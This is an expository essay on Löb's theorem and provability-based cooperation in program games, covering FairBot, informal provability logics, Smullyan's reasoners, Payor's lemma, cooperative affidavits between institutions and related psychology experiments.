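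This is still a formal standard, although it can grow. One might defend it as a description of informal reasoning by arguing that anyone who accepts S is already committed to S₁, and so to S₂. Halbach doubts this. Even the first step makes some consistent systems inconsistent. One example is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. Adding the statement that this system is consistent produces a contradiction. Such systems are unsound, so a defender could reply that nobody should have accepted them.

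Halbach's main example is harder to dismiss. He adds to Peano Arithmetic a truth predicate that also applies to sentences containing it, with axioms such as "a negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates is not". The resulting theory proves no arithmetic statements that Peano Arithmetic doesn't already prove. He then adds the claim that everything provable so far is true, and repeats this step. After any finite number of repetitions, the theory proves only true statements about numbers. But combining all these theories and adding the claim once more produces an inconsistent theory.

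It is debatable whether the starting theory was reasonable, and Halbach says that more examples are needed. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks people who accept a system quickly adopt a theory of truth for it, piece together an informal argument that the system is sound, and then forget the extra assumptions they used. For Peano Arithmetic, few mathematicians would object to these mild assumptions. But Halbach's suspicion counts against giving players a rule that they should trust whatever system they are using.

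### Changing the logic

The remaining replies keep one notion of proof and change the rules of inference. *Many-Valued Logic of Informal Provability* (Pawlowski and Urbaniak, 2018) gives each statement one of three values, which amount to provable, refutable and neither. The value of a compound statement doesn't always follow from the values of its parts. If neither the Riemann Hypothesis nor its negation is provable, the statement that one or the other is true is still provable by ordinary logic. But if we join two unrelated undecided conjectures with "or", the result may well be undecided. The table for "or" therefore has to allow both values, which is why logicians call the approach non-deterministic.

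In T-BAT, a later version of the logic, the reflection principle is valid and Löb's theorem isn't. The reflection principle matches the intuition that whatever mathematicians prove is true. Without Löb's theorem, the FairBots' argument loses its last step, so it no longer shows that mutual cooperation follows from the two policies.

The logic is not yet ready for program games. *Informal Provability, First-Order BAT Logic and First Steps Towards a Formal Theory* (Pawlowski and Urbaniak, 2022) extends BAT, a logic of this family, to "for all" and "there exists", with the stated aim of using it in arithmetic, which needs both. A theory of programs that read each other would need arithmetic too.

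Priest considers two other rules one could give up. One is contraction, which allows a step from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B", in effect using the same premise twice. Line 4 of the argument about G and the proof of Löb's theorem both depend on contraction, so giving it up blocks the contradiction and the argument for cooperation. Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would also be lost.

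The other candidate for rejection is modus ponens, the step from A and "if A then B" to B. Priest finds this option more promising, even though it sounds worse. Some theories of arithmetic without modus ponens prove every true statement about numbers and every instance of the reflection principle. They also prove some contradictions, including both G and its negation, but they don't prove every statement.

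Löb's proof fails in these theories, but the result might hold for some other reason. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is provable, and Löb proved his theorem to show that it is. "FairBot cooperates with its own copy" has the same form, because it is true exactly when it is provable. Priest reports that Henkin's question is still open for the inconsistent theories, so his report leaves open whether FairBot would cooperate with itself there.

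Even a positive answer would be less useful to Alice. Since these theories prove both G and its negation, they prove at least one statement that is false on the usual reading of arithmetic. So a proof that Bob cooperates would not guarantee that he does, and Alice needed that guarantee to avoid getting 0.

### Trusting a successor

Whenever Alice lets someone else act on a proof, she relies on a proof she hasn't seen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper about self-modifying artificial agents. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021), Morgan Rogers's post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as follows.

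A designer who reasons in a logic L builds a successor that also reasons in L. The successor may act only after it has proved that its action will achieve the designer's goal. The designer can't predict which action that will be, or she could have chosen it herself. So before she switches the successor on, she would like to prove "if the successor proves p, then p" for every p it might prove. By Löb's theorem, L proves this only for those p that it already proves. She can prove that a successor is trustworthy if its logic is strictly weaker than hers, but not if it is as strong. If each successor builds another under the same rule, the logic has to get weaker every time. The same problem affects a single reasoner who wants to rely on her own future conclusions.

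A player in a program game is a designer of this kind, because she submits a program and can't intervene afterwards. If Alice reasons only in Peano Arithmetic, she can't even prove that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. She can submit FairBot anyway, but her confidence that it won't be exploited has to come from something other than a proof in Peano Arithmetic.

Rogers argues that a reasoner's trust in her logic L always comes from outside L, because no logic can guarantee that its symbols match the world. A chess player who has never heard of castling may reason flawlessly and still be wrong about what her opponent can do. Anyone who acts on her own reasoning must therefore already believe that it is sound. Because this belief lies outside L, experience can correct it. The belief applies to any proof in L, whoever produced it. Rogers accepts Löb's theorem but denies that it is an obstacle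 to trust.

In the comments, Abram Demski asked what this belief does. If the designer adds it to her logic as an axiom, she gets a stronger logic, L′. She can then trust a successor that uses L, but not one that uses L′ and so shares her new belief. If she doesn't add it, her reasoning doesn't change, as Rogers had already said. Rogers suggested that both agents reason in L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski replied that this restates the original difficulty, because the agents still can't endorse the logic they actually use. He also compared a belief that leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged to a talisman carried in its back pocket.

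He later conceded part of the point, writing that he had been wrong to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Rogers is right that an agent can rely on a proof without first proving that proofs are reliable, as DUPOC(k) shows. Demski is also right that a belief affects behaviour only if some rule connects it to an action, and that a designer has to write that rule down.

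The difficulty is also smaller if the successor shows the designer its proof before acting. She can then check that proof and reach the conclusion herself, without having to trust the successor in general. Löb's theorem matters when she has to approve proofs before seeing them, for example when the successor works faster than she can check.

### What an informal standard has to specify

Suppose Alice follows an informal version of FairBot's rule, "cooperate if you can prove informally that your opponent will". To work out what two such players do, we first have to decide what "prove" means. If proving something means really establishing it, the reflection principle is trivially true and Alice can't be exploited, but she can't always tell whether she has established something or only thinks she has. If it means finding an argument convincing, she can tell, but convincing arguments are sometimes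 wrong, so her opponent Bob could exploit her with a good enough fallacy.

The theorist also has to decide whether players may use "my proofs are true" as a premise in a proof. If they may, players with ordinary logic and a single notion of proof can't have unrestricted self-reference. Under the S4 rules without that self-reference, the players' policies allow mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally. If the premise is not allowed, the players can keep self-reference, and they cooperate by Löb's argument, provided that their informal proofs meet the derivability conditions. Alice may still believe that her proofs are true, but she can't use that belief in an argument about what Bob will do.

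Finally, the theorist has to say which policies the players may adopt and take as known. Alice can easily state in plain English her promise to defect unless someone can prove that she will defect, and this promise brings back the contradiction even when the language has no other means of self-reference. Writing down a formal system's axioms and rules settles all of these questions. Two people who have agreed only to be convinced by good arguments could disagree about whether Löb's argument is a good one without either of them making a mistake, because their agreement leaves these questions open.

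## How little a reasoner must satisfy for the argument to work

Another way to model informal reasoners is to leave open what counts as a proof and list only the rules that a player's beliefs must follow. Löb's theorem requires the three derivability conditions and a sentence that refers to itself, and it applies to any player whose beliefs meet these requirements, wherever the beliefs come from. People are more likely to meet the requirements if there are fewer of them.

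### Reasoners defined by what they believe

The logician Raymond Smullyan took this approach in a 1986 conference paper, *Logicians who reason about themselves*, and in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). He replaces the formal system with a reasoner, so "the system proves p" becomes "the reasoner believes p". The book defines four types of reasoner, and each type also follows the rules of the types above it in the table.

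| Type | What the type adds | Counterpart for the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She believes every tautology (a statement true by its logical form alone). If she believes p and "if p then q", she believes q. | Ordinary logic |
| 2 | She believes "if I believe p and 'if p then q', I will believe q". | Condition 2 |
| 3 | If she believes p, she believes that she believes p. | Condition 1 |
| 4 | She believes "if I believe p, I will believe that I believe p". | Condition 3 |

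There is no need for a type 5, because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that she is of type 4.

People cannot be even type 1 reasoners, because there are infinitely many tautologies to believe. Smullyan admits that believing them all implies "something like immortality". He requires only that the reasoner reach each belief eventually, but a player who has to move by a deadline may not reach the beliefs it needs in time.

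Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, she believes that if she believes p, then p is true. This is the reflection principle with belief in place of proof. A reasoner is modest if she believes this conditional only for those p that she already believes. By Löb's theorem, a reasoner of type 4 is modest if, for every q, she has a sentence that she believes is equivalent to "if I believe this sentence, then q".

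### A cure that depends on belief

Smullyan's best-known illustration is a patient of type 4 whose doctor tells him that a cure will work if he believes that it will. The cure is on an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The patient trusts his doctor and believes these rules. When he arrives, a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The patient reasons as follows:

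1. Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. Then I'll believe what he told me, that the cure will work if I believe he is a knight.
2. I'll also believe that I believe he is a knight.
3. From these two beliefs I'll conclude that the cure will work. My doctor says that if I believe this, it will.
4. So if I believe the native is a knight, the cure will work. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
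5. Now I do believe he is a knight, so by step 4 the cure will work.

This is the usual proof of Löb's theorem in ordinary words, with the native's remark in place of the sentence ψ. The cure works if the doctor was right; otherwise, the patient has reached a false belief without making a mistake in logic. As Smullyan points out, it doesn't matter whether the native is a knight, or even whether the island's rules hold, as long as the patient believes the rules.

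A human patient might not believe what he has heard about the island. In a related puzzle, a native's remark leads a reasoner to believe something while also believing that she doesn't believe it, and Smullyan writes that her wisest course is to stop believing the island's rules. People can understand a self-referring remark without accepting it as a premise, but Peano Arithmetic can't reject the equivalences that make its sentences refer to themselves, because it proves them.

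In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' policies replace the doctor's promise. Suppose that Alice and Bob each cooperate if they believe that both of them will. Then if they both believe that both will cooperate, both will. To apply the patient's argument here, we have to read "I believe" as "we both believe". This makes step 2 much harder, because the patient only had to notice his own belief, while Alice and Bob each have to know what the other believes. FairBots don't have this problem, because any system that includes arithmetic can confirm that a given proof exists, but people can't inspect each other's beliefs in this way.

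### Whether people can avoid Löb's theorem

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that a realistic model of human reasoners has to deal with Löb's theorem. People can think about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2", so a logic of human belief should include them. The standard logic of belief already includes the three derivability conditions, so Löb's theorem applies once these sentences are added. The logic also has an axiom that nobody believes a contradiction, and the reasoner believes the axioms. She is therefore sure that she doesn't believe 0 = 1, so she believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, she believes 0 = 1.

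Ahrenbach concludes that theorists should weaken one of the axioms. He also argues that game theorists can't exclude self-reference, because they already use it when they define common knowledge of p as "p, and everybody knows this sentence". This argument is weaker, since Aumann's model includes common knowledge and is consistent. Unlike ψ, the definition doesn't put the sentence in the "if" part of a conditional, and a theory can allow the definition's kind of self-reference without allowing ψ's.

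### Three abilities

The bounded version of Löb's theorem also involves the length of proofs. Critch and colleagues ask whether their results would hold for players who form beliefs in some other way, for example by machine learning. They list three features of the players' reasoning that the proof depends on:

1. The language of the player's beliefs can express numbers and computable functions, and can introduce and expand abbreviations.
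2. The player has a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs.
3. The language can describe these derivations as objects and refer to their cost, for example in time or space.

They don't expect a player who lacks one of these features to behave as the theorems predict. But they consider all three to be features of general intelligence, in the sense that adding a missing one would make a reasoner better at deduction, so they see some reason to expect the results to apply to highly general reasoners.

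Most adults have these abilities to some extent. They can count, draw conclusions, and recognize when an argument is too long. But the criterion for general intelligence is too broad, because a perfect memory would also make people better at deduction, and they are generally intelligent without one.

The theorem also requires more than these abilities. Its proof assumes that a player can always confirm a derivation with another derivation that isn't much longer. But a player who can describe her derivations may have forgotten half of them, and so be unable to confirm those.

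The computer scientists polled by Critch and colleagues surely had all three abilities, yet nearly all of them wrongly predicted that two DUPOCs would defect. DUPOC(k) tries every text up to its length limit, whereas a person with the same abilities may give up long before reaching it.

Nothing on the list requires the player's beliefs to be true. So two players who learned their beliefs from data might cooperate with each other and still be exploitable, as a FairBot with an unsound proof system would be.

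### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that does some of the work of Löb's theorem with fewer assumptions. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, presents it and applies it to groups of players. Payor's lemma says that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x) (a tautology)
2. □x → □(□x → x) (conditions 1 and 2, from line 1)
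3. □(□x → x) → x (the hypothesis of the lemma)
4. □x → x (from lines 2 and 3)
5. □(□x → x) (condition 1, from line 4)
6. x (from lines 3 and 5)

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. The usual proof needs ψ and condition 3 to derive x from it, but here the hypothesis in line 3 gives x directly once line 5 is available. The lemma therefore uses only conditions 1 and 2. The post emphasises that the proof doesn't need ψ, but doesn't mention that condition 3 is also unnecessary.

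To use the lemma, the players need a different policy from FairBot's. Let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each player cooperates if she can prove □x → x, meaning that if everyone's cooperation is provable, everyone cooperates. If every player has this policy, line 3 holds and everyone cooperates. The post gives the theorem for three players, who can use different proof systems as long as each system extends Peano Arithmetic. It estimates that the argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 if one has to prove Löb's theorem first.

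The self-reference is now in the policy instead of the proof, because each player's action depends on what is provable about x, and x includes that action. A programmer still needs a way to make the program refer to itself.

Payor's lemma has a different hypothesis from Löb's theorem, so it isn't a shorter form of the same result. FairBots satisfy □x → x, and deriving line 3 of Payor's proof from that requires Löb's theorem. Condition 3 can't be dropped from Löb's theorem in general. Smullyan presents a result that Saul Kripke, D. H. J. de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin found independently: any reasoner of type 3 who believes she is modest is also of type 4. So a type 3 reasoner who believes Löb's theorem about herself, for every statement, also satisfies condition 3.

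The lemma also doesn't address safety. The post calls its players unexploitable, which is right for players who share a sound system, but the proof of this uses Löb's theorem. If Alice cooperates, she has a proof of □x → x. By Löb's theorem there is then a proof of x, so everyone cooperates.

### Fairness as the absence of betrayal

A 2026 definition of fairness turns Payor's idea into something a player could plausibly think. Its author could follow the proof that two FairBots cooperate but found it discouraging, because it was hard to imagine being one of the players and deciding to cooperate. If we call something possible when there is no proof against it, then FairBot defects exactly when it is possible that its opponent defects. Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection between two FairBots, but it doesn't give either player an obvious reason to stop worrying about the other.

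The new definition of a fair player uses the idea of betrayal. Bob betrays Alice if he defects even though there is a proof that she cooperates. A fair player defects exactly when it is possible that her opponent betrays her. If A means that Alice cooperates and B means that Bob cooperates, then Alice is fair if A ↔ □(□A → B).

Mutual cooperation follows in three steps:

1. A fair player never betrays anyone. Suppose that Alice is fair and there is a proof that Bob cooperates. He would have to defect to betray her, so there is also a proof that he doesn't betray her. Since she is fair, she cooperates.
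2. If Bob knows that Alice is fair, he can go through step 1 himself, so he knows that she won't betray him. He is fair too, so he cooperates.
3. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that Alice cooperates.

The author can imagine reasoning this way because it is about the other player's character. Bob only has to think that Alice is fair, that fair players don't betray anyone, and that he can therefore cooperate. He doesn't have to go back and forth between what she thinks and what he thinks.

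We can also picture the proof as taking place over successive days, where a statement counts as provable today if it was true yesterday. FairBot then becomes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, and two such players can go on defecting forever. Under the new rule, a player defects only if betrayed the day before, where betrayal means defecting the day after the other player cooperated. Suppose Bob defects on Wednesday. Then Alice betrayed him on Tuesday, so he cooperated on Monday. But Alice would have defected on Tuesday only if Bob had betrayed her on Monday, which means he defected that day. He can't have both cooperated and defected on Monday, so he doesn't defect on Wednesday.

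In Peano Arithmetic, the old and new definitions of fairness are equivalent, but proving this still requires Löb's theorem. Suppose that Alice follows the old rule and cooperates exactly when there is a proof that Bob does. If there is such a proof, it also shows that Bob won't betray her, as in step 1. The difficulty is in the other direction:

1. Suppose there is a proof that Bob won't betray Alice, that is, a proof of □A → B.
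2. By Alice's rule and condition 3, if Bob's cooperation is provable, hers is too. So there is also a proof of □B → B.
3. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of B.

The three-step proof of cooperation therefore applies to programs written with the new rule. Extending it to the original FairBots still requires Löb's theorem.

### A proof that refers to itself

Critch and colleagues tried to simplify the original argument in another way, by keeping FairBot's rule and looking for a better proof of Löb's theorem. Their first open problem asks whether, given □C → C, one can prove C using this template:

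1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
4. Therefore C.

They conjectured that this is possible and adapted the template into a cooperative statement that two institutions could sign. Critch explained its appeal in a 2022 post, *Open technical problem*. Human documents often refer to themselves, as a contract does with "this agreement", but single sentences like ψ rarely do. He wanted a proof structured like a quine, a program that prints its own text, and thought he could probably produce one in about three months.

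Readers of the post doubted that the result would be simpler. One commenter objected that step 1 can't spell out a check of the whole proof. The check would need at least one step for every step of the proof, and three more steps would follow it, so the proof would be infinitely long. Step 1 therefore has to refer to the proof indirectly, and the commenter argued that any way of doing this would repeat the work of the usual proof.

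The commenter supported this with a comparison to the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. A standard device there, the Y combinator, takes a function f and produces something that f leaves unchanged. The commenter described Löb's theorem as the same device with an extra layer of quotation. Someone who finds the Y combinator confusing could instead write f(f(f(…))) without end, but no finite program has that form. Applying f once more to what the Y combinator produces is no simpler. A simpler proof of Löb's theorem would give programmers a simpler way to write self-reference, and the commenter didn't expect one to exist.

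Another reader asked why the template wouldn't prove every statement, since the assumption □C → C appears only in step 3. Step 1 depends on the assumption too. Step 1 is the claim that a particular number is the code of a proof of C, which is true only if the proof reaches C. One can make step 1 precise by citing the code of the usual proof of Löb's theorem. The resulting argument is valid, but checking it requires going through the usual proof first.

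Critch accepted much of this. He expected sceptics to find even a successful version harder and less efficient than the usual proof, and said he would agree with them. He still thought it would help people who are more comfortable with self-referring documents than with self-referring sentences. When a reader pointed to a computer-checked proof by Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein, he replied that it still used a sentence like ψ.

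The sceptics' case is strong if the goal is a shorter proof, but Critch's goal was partly educational, and people can find a longer proof easier to follow. A successful version might help more people understand why FairBots cooperate, but it would prove the same theorem, so it wouldn't by itself widen the range of reasoners to whom the theorem applies.

### Using the shorter arguments with people

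Payor's lemma and the betrayal rule reduce what the players need to know about each other. For Bob to cooperate in the three-step argument, he has to be fair, know that Alice is fair, and know that she can draw one simple conclusion. He doesn't need to know what she knows about him. Löb's argument requires much more if we read the box as "we both believe". Condition 3 then means that if both players believe something, they both believe that they both believe it, and so on, which amounts to common belief. It is more realistic to require that both players know about each other's fairness.

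But the betrayal rule protects Alice less well when the players are people. Suppose Bob cooperates if he knows that Alice will, and otherwise defects. Alice knows this about him, but he knows nothing about her. He would never defect while knowing that she cooperates, so he can't betray her, and so she cooperates, following her rule. Bob doesn't know that she will cooperate, so he defects. Alice gets 0 even though Bob hasn't betrayed her.

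This can't happen to programs that search the same sound system. If Alice's program cooperates, there is a proof that Bob's program won't betray it. By condition 3, the existence of that proof is provable, so her program's cooperation is provable too. Defecting would then be a betrayal, which the proof rules out, so Bob's program cooperates. This argument that fair players are safe needs condition 3, which isn't needed to show that they cooperate.

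The new policies also fail for players who use "my proofs are true" as a premise in their proofs. Under the policy for Payor's lemma, Alice cooperates if she can prove □x → x. With that premise, she can prove this for every x, so she cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot.

The betrayal rule leads to a contradiction instead. Suppose Alice is fair and everyone knows that Bob always defects. Then Bob betrays her if and only if her cooperation is provable.

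1. Suppose that Alice's cooperation is provable. Then she cooperates, because what is provable is true. By her rule, there must be a proof that Bob won't betray her, that is, a proof that her cooperation isn't provable. What is provable is true, so her cooperation isn't provable, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So Alice's cooperation isn't provable, and Bob won't betray her.
3. Since this is now proved, Alice cooperates by her rule. But that means her cooperation is provable after all.

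Peano Arithmetic can't carry out step 1, because it doesn't prove that its proofs are true. A program with Alice's rule therefore finds no proof that Bob won't betray it, and defects. If Alice wants to keep her trust as a premise, she could avoid the contradiction by adding an exception to her rule and defecting against anyone she can prove will defect. But if Bob's rule has the same exception, mutual defection is consistent again, because each would be defecting against a known defector.

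## People and institutions reasoning in ordinary language

Critch has tried to show that Löb's argument works in English as well as in arithmetic. In his example, other people receive ordinary invitations to a party, but the host sends you this message: "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited." Critch argues that if you think about this message for long enough, you can conclude that you're invited.

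In his example, a statement is implicit if it follows by logical inference from things you know. Whatever you know outright is implicit too, since every statement follows from itself. So □p means "p follows from what you know", with no formal system behind it. Let ψ be the sentence "If this sentence is implicit, then you're invited." The argument then runs:

1. ψ amounts to "if ψ is implicit, you're invited". (This spells out the words "this sentence".)
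2. If ψ is implicit, then it's implicit that you're invited.
3. If it's implicit that you're invited, you're invited. (This is the host's message.)
4. If ψ is implicit, you're invited. (from lines 2 and 3)
5. ψ is true. (Line 4 is what ψ claims.)
6. ψ is implicit. (You reached line 5 from things you know.)
7. You're invited. (from lines 4 and 6)

Line 2 is the hardest to justify. Suppose ψ is implicit. You can retrace the inference that leads to ψ, so it's also implicit that ψ is implicit. By line 1, it's implicit that if ψ is implicit, you're invited. Together, these two results make it implicit that you're invited. Retracing the inference is the third derivability condition in plain words, combining the two results is the second, and line 6 uses the first.

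Critch claims only that the pattern can occur in any language that can describe its own inferences, including English. He warns that the argument isn't a theorem about people. Arguments in natural language almost never are, because human thinking doesn't fit any precise definition of rationality. Someone might accept every premise and still find the conclusion unconvincing. He chose an invitation because invitations often refer to themselves, as in "you are hereby invited".

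The example supports that claim, since a person can understand all seven lines without knowing how to code sentences as numbers. But the guest has to do more than Smullyan's patient, who got his self-referring sentence from a native on the island. The host never mentions ψ, and a guest who doesn't think of it will probably just find the message odd.

### What "implicit" has to mean

Critch doesn't discuss the obvious objection that line 3 seems to be true whatever p is. You can only know things that are true, and whatever follows from true statements is true. So if p is implicit, p is true, and the host has told you nothing new.

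The problem appears when we replace "you're invited" with "you'll win the lottery" throughout the argument. Nobody has to send you a message this time, because you can work out line 3 yourself: if things you know imply that you'll win, then you'll win. The other lines follow as before, and you conclude that you'll win. In the same way, you could prove that you'll lose. This is the same conflict between Löb's theorem and the reflection principle, in ordinary words.

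Critch answers a related worry, that ψ is Curry's paradox with "implicit" in place of "true". He replies that being implicit is different from being true, and that sentences can refer to their own implicitness without paradox. The two do differ, since there is a true statement about how many coins are in a stranger's pocket, but it doesn't follow from anything you know.

This doesn't answer the objection, because the lottery argument assumes only that whatever is implicit is true and that you know this. It doesn't require every truth to be implicit. The first assumption is true by Critch's definition, and anyone who understands the word "know" can work out the second.

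Changing the definition of "implicit" can still rescue the invitation. A statement could instead count as implicit if it follows from a list of your beliefs, some of which may be false. The list would leave out the claim "everything on this list is true." The lottery argument then stops at line 3, because nothing on the list supports that line. The host's message now makes a difference, because if you believe it, it goes on the list, and the list then implies that you're invited.

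The argument also depends on when the list was made. It works only if the host means your beliefs after reading the message. If the host means your beliefs before reading it, line 6 fails, because you needed the message to reach line 5. But this second reading is at least as natural, since a guest could easily take the message as a promise to honour any hints the host had already dropped, and then try to remember some.

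The repaired argument is still far less formal than a proof in Peano Arithmetic, since nobody has to specify a language or a set of axioms. But the guest and the host must agree on which beliefs can be used as premises, and the guest's general trust in her own beliefs can't be one of them. People who talk about what is "implied" don't usually settle either point.

Unlike the lottery player, the host can make his message true by acting on it, because he decides who is invited. If a guest turns up and explains her reasoning, he can let her in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice can likewise make the statement "if I'm sure that Bob will cooperate, I'll cooperate" true by following it as a policy. An institution can go further and write such a policy into its rules.

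### An affidavit for two institutions

Critch and colleagues wrote a document for two institutions of this kind to sign, which they call a cooperative affidavit. Each institution is "DUPOC-like", meaning that its policies, culture and staff will make it cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives of each have inspected the other and attached their findings. In summary, the document then argues:

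1. This document and the attached records are a self-evident and self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. The members of both institutions can read and understand the document, so they can tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution will cooperate once it concludes that the other will.
4. Therefore both institutions will cooperate.

The affidavit is a signed statement of fact, not a contract, and it adds no penalty for defecting. The institutions' existing policies lead them to cooperate once it is signed. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is circular, but reply that some circular arguments about reasoners are valid by the bounded Löb theorem. They think most of the work is in adopting the right policies and inspecting each other well enough to make those policies common knowledge.

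Only part of the affidavit is logic. The rest consists of claims about the institutions, and any of these could be false.

| Part of the affidavit | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Attached records | The inspection | Managers ignore the written rules, or change them after the inspectors leave |
| Step 1 | Self-reference | Readers see only an assertion of what they wanted to have proved |
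| Step 2 | The readers | The people who make the decision haven't read the document or don't believe it |
| Step 3 | Policy and culture | An institution is sure that the other will cooperate and takes the 3 points |
| Step 4 | Logic | It can't fail if steps 2 and 3 are true |

Step 1 corresponds to "This proof is a proof of C" in the template that Critch and colleagues hoped to turn into a new proof of Löb's theorem. If the institutions reasoned as DUPOC does, they could skip this step and use the standard proof, starting from mutual knowledge of each other's policies. Real institutions are unlikely to do that. For them, the signed prediction is useful mainly because each side can see that the other has read the same argument.

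But the same two institutions could instead sign a document with "cooperate" replaced by "defect" throughout. Step 3 becomes "each institution will defect once it concludes that the other will", which is also true of DUPOC-like institutions. They cooperate only when they are sure the other will cooperate, and an institution that has concluded the other will defect is not sure of that. The same four steps then lead to the conclusion that both will defect.

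The two predictions can't both be correct. Since the documents have the same form and step 3 is true in both, step 1 can't be self-evident from the argument's form. Step 1 is true only if the institutions believe the prediction, and whether they do depends on which document they sign and how seriously they take it.

FairBots don't have this problem, because the argument for their mutual defection would require Peano Arithmetic to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. That limitation singles out cooperation for the programs, but it doesn't apply to people reading the affidavit, who take it for granted that they won't be sure of two contradictory things.

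Critch and colleagues warn about self-fulfilling defection between CUPOD-like institutions. Two such institutions might be cooperating mainly because they don't understand each other, while each is ready to defect if it becomes confident that the other will. If they reveal their inner workings to each other, a prediction of defection could cause them to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions which expect to become transparent should consider becoming DUPOC-like first. This is sensible because a DUPOC-like institution is at least hard to exploit. But the change removes less of the danger for institutions than for programs, since DUPOC-like institutions run by people can also reason their way into mutual defection.

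The inspection is another weak point. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) reviews experiments in which people judged the same evidence differently depending on how the question was asked. In one, 170 people read about a custody dispute. Parent A was average in every way. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Half the participants decided which parent should get custody, and 64% of them chose B. The other half decided which parent should be denied custody, and 55% of them also chose B.

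Shafir and colleagues explain this by saying that people look for reasons in favour when they choose and reasons against when they reject. Parent B offers more of both. Similarly, a team of inspectors looking for reasons to expect cooperation might approve records that a team looking for reasons to expect defection would reject. A proof checker would give both teams the same result.

Inspectors can rarely be certain. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions which see each other imperfectly might still cooperate, and they point to the probabilistic version of DUPOC. But that program has a formal proof that its opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability. An inspector who feels 90% confident after a week of interviews has no such proof, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

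### How much openness the usual theory needs

Critch and colleagues argue, against the objection that the affidavit requires an unrealistic amount of mutual understanding, that a Nash equilibrium often requires a good deal of it too. They quote the economist Hervé Moulin, who calls Nash equilibria "self-fulfilling prophecies". If a mediator recommends an equilibrium, nobody gains by departing from it as long as the others follow it, but this doesn't explain why anyone should expect them to. Alice might think that Bob could prefer something safer, change her own plan, and expect him to reason the same way about her.

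To reach the equilibrium, the players have to talk until their expectations agree. Critch and colleagues point out that the players by then understand each other fairly well, and ask why they don't use this understanding to reveal binding commitments and do better. They limit the suggestion to institutions and software that can change how they work.

This is a good question about games with several equilibria, where players have to guess which one the others expect, but it has less force in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is better for Alice whatever Bob does, so she can reach the equilibrium without knowing anything about him. Cooperation by affidavit needs inspections, an agreed document and a policy that both sides trust, so the openness it requires is an extra burden in this game.

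### Cooperation that feels like Löb's theorem

Critch says a couple of dozen people have asked him whether Löb's theorem describes how humans naturally cooperate. He thinks it probably does sometimes, and he distinguishes two ways it might.

Cooperation is functionally Löbian if people expect each other to cooperate and this expectation makes them do it. The hypothesis and conclusion of Löb's theorem then match what happens, but the reasoning that connects them can take any form. Cooperation is procedurally Löbian if this reasoning also resembles the steps of the theorem's proof.

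Critch's example of procedurally Löbian cooperation is a group of friends who might do something together. Here the box means that a feeling "checks out", in whatever way a person checks feelings. He starts with a feeling, c, that everyone will join in, and wonders whether it's right. Then he has a more tentative feeling, ψ, which amounts to "if this feeling checks out, we'll all join in". He isn't sure of ψ, but he is sure that it amounts to this.

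Let c be the claim that the group will cooperate. A member of the group knows that ψ is little more than the hope that everyone will join in, so if ψ checks out, c does too. He also knows that if c checks out, he'll feel part of a team and do his share, and he thinks the others are like him. Together these thoughts make ψ feel true to him. He notices that ψ feels true, which means it has checked out, and he concludes that the group will cooperate.

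Critch gives examples of cooperation that doesn't fit either description. Alice gives Bob food because he's hungry and expects nothing back. A farm inspector picks up her colleague every morning because it's her job, even when he's rude. Tit for tat responds to what the other player did last time, not to what he is about to do. Other cases are ambiguous. Two people who each try to be slightly nicer than the other might be repaying past kindness or responding to the kindness they expect.

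He estimates that his own instinctive cooperation in groups is functionally Löbian around 40% of the time and procedurally Löbian around 10% of the time. He doesn't know the figures for other people but suspects they could be higher, because he considers himself somewhat disagreeable. He presents this as opinion, based on mathematics, reflection and speculation, not on systematic psychological studies.

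These figures are therefore one person's impression of his own mind. Shafir and colleagues explain why psychologists are wary of such reports. People sometimes don't know what determined their choices, and when asked to explain, they come up with reasons that weren't the real ones. Many researchers have responded by studying only what people choose.

The 10% figure is the weaker of the two. People can fairly easily notice that they helped because they expected others to help, but a feeling about whether that very feeling is correct is much harder to notice, and Critch already knew the proof when he looked for one. Someone who had never heard of Löb's theorem might say of the same evening that he gradually became more hopeful.

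The two ideas also differ in how researchers could test them. To look for functionally Löbian cooperation, an experimenter can change what people expect of each other and see whether they cooperate more. Procedurally Löbian cooperation leads to the same choices, so an experimenter can't detect it by counting choices.

### Players who know what the other has done

If Alice cooperates whenever she is sure that Bob will, she should cooperate when a reliable source tells her that he has. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported an experiment that put students in this situation. The students played a series of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and were told that they faced a different student each time. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, in some games they learned that they had been randomly selected for a "bonus group"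 and could see the other player's choice before making their own.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (Nasu and Maruyama, 2026) reports that participants defected in 97% of games when they knew the other player had defected, in 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and in only 63% when they didn't know.

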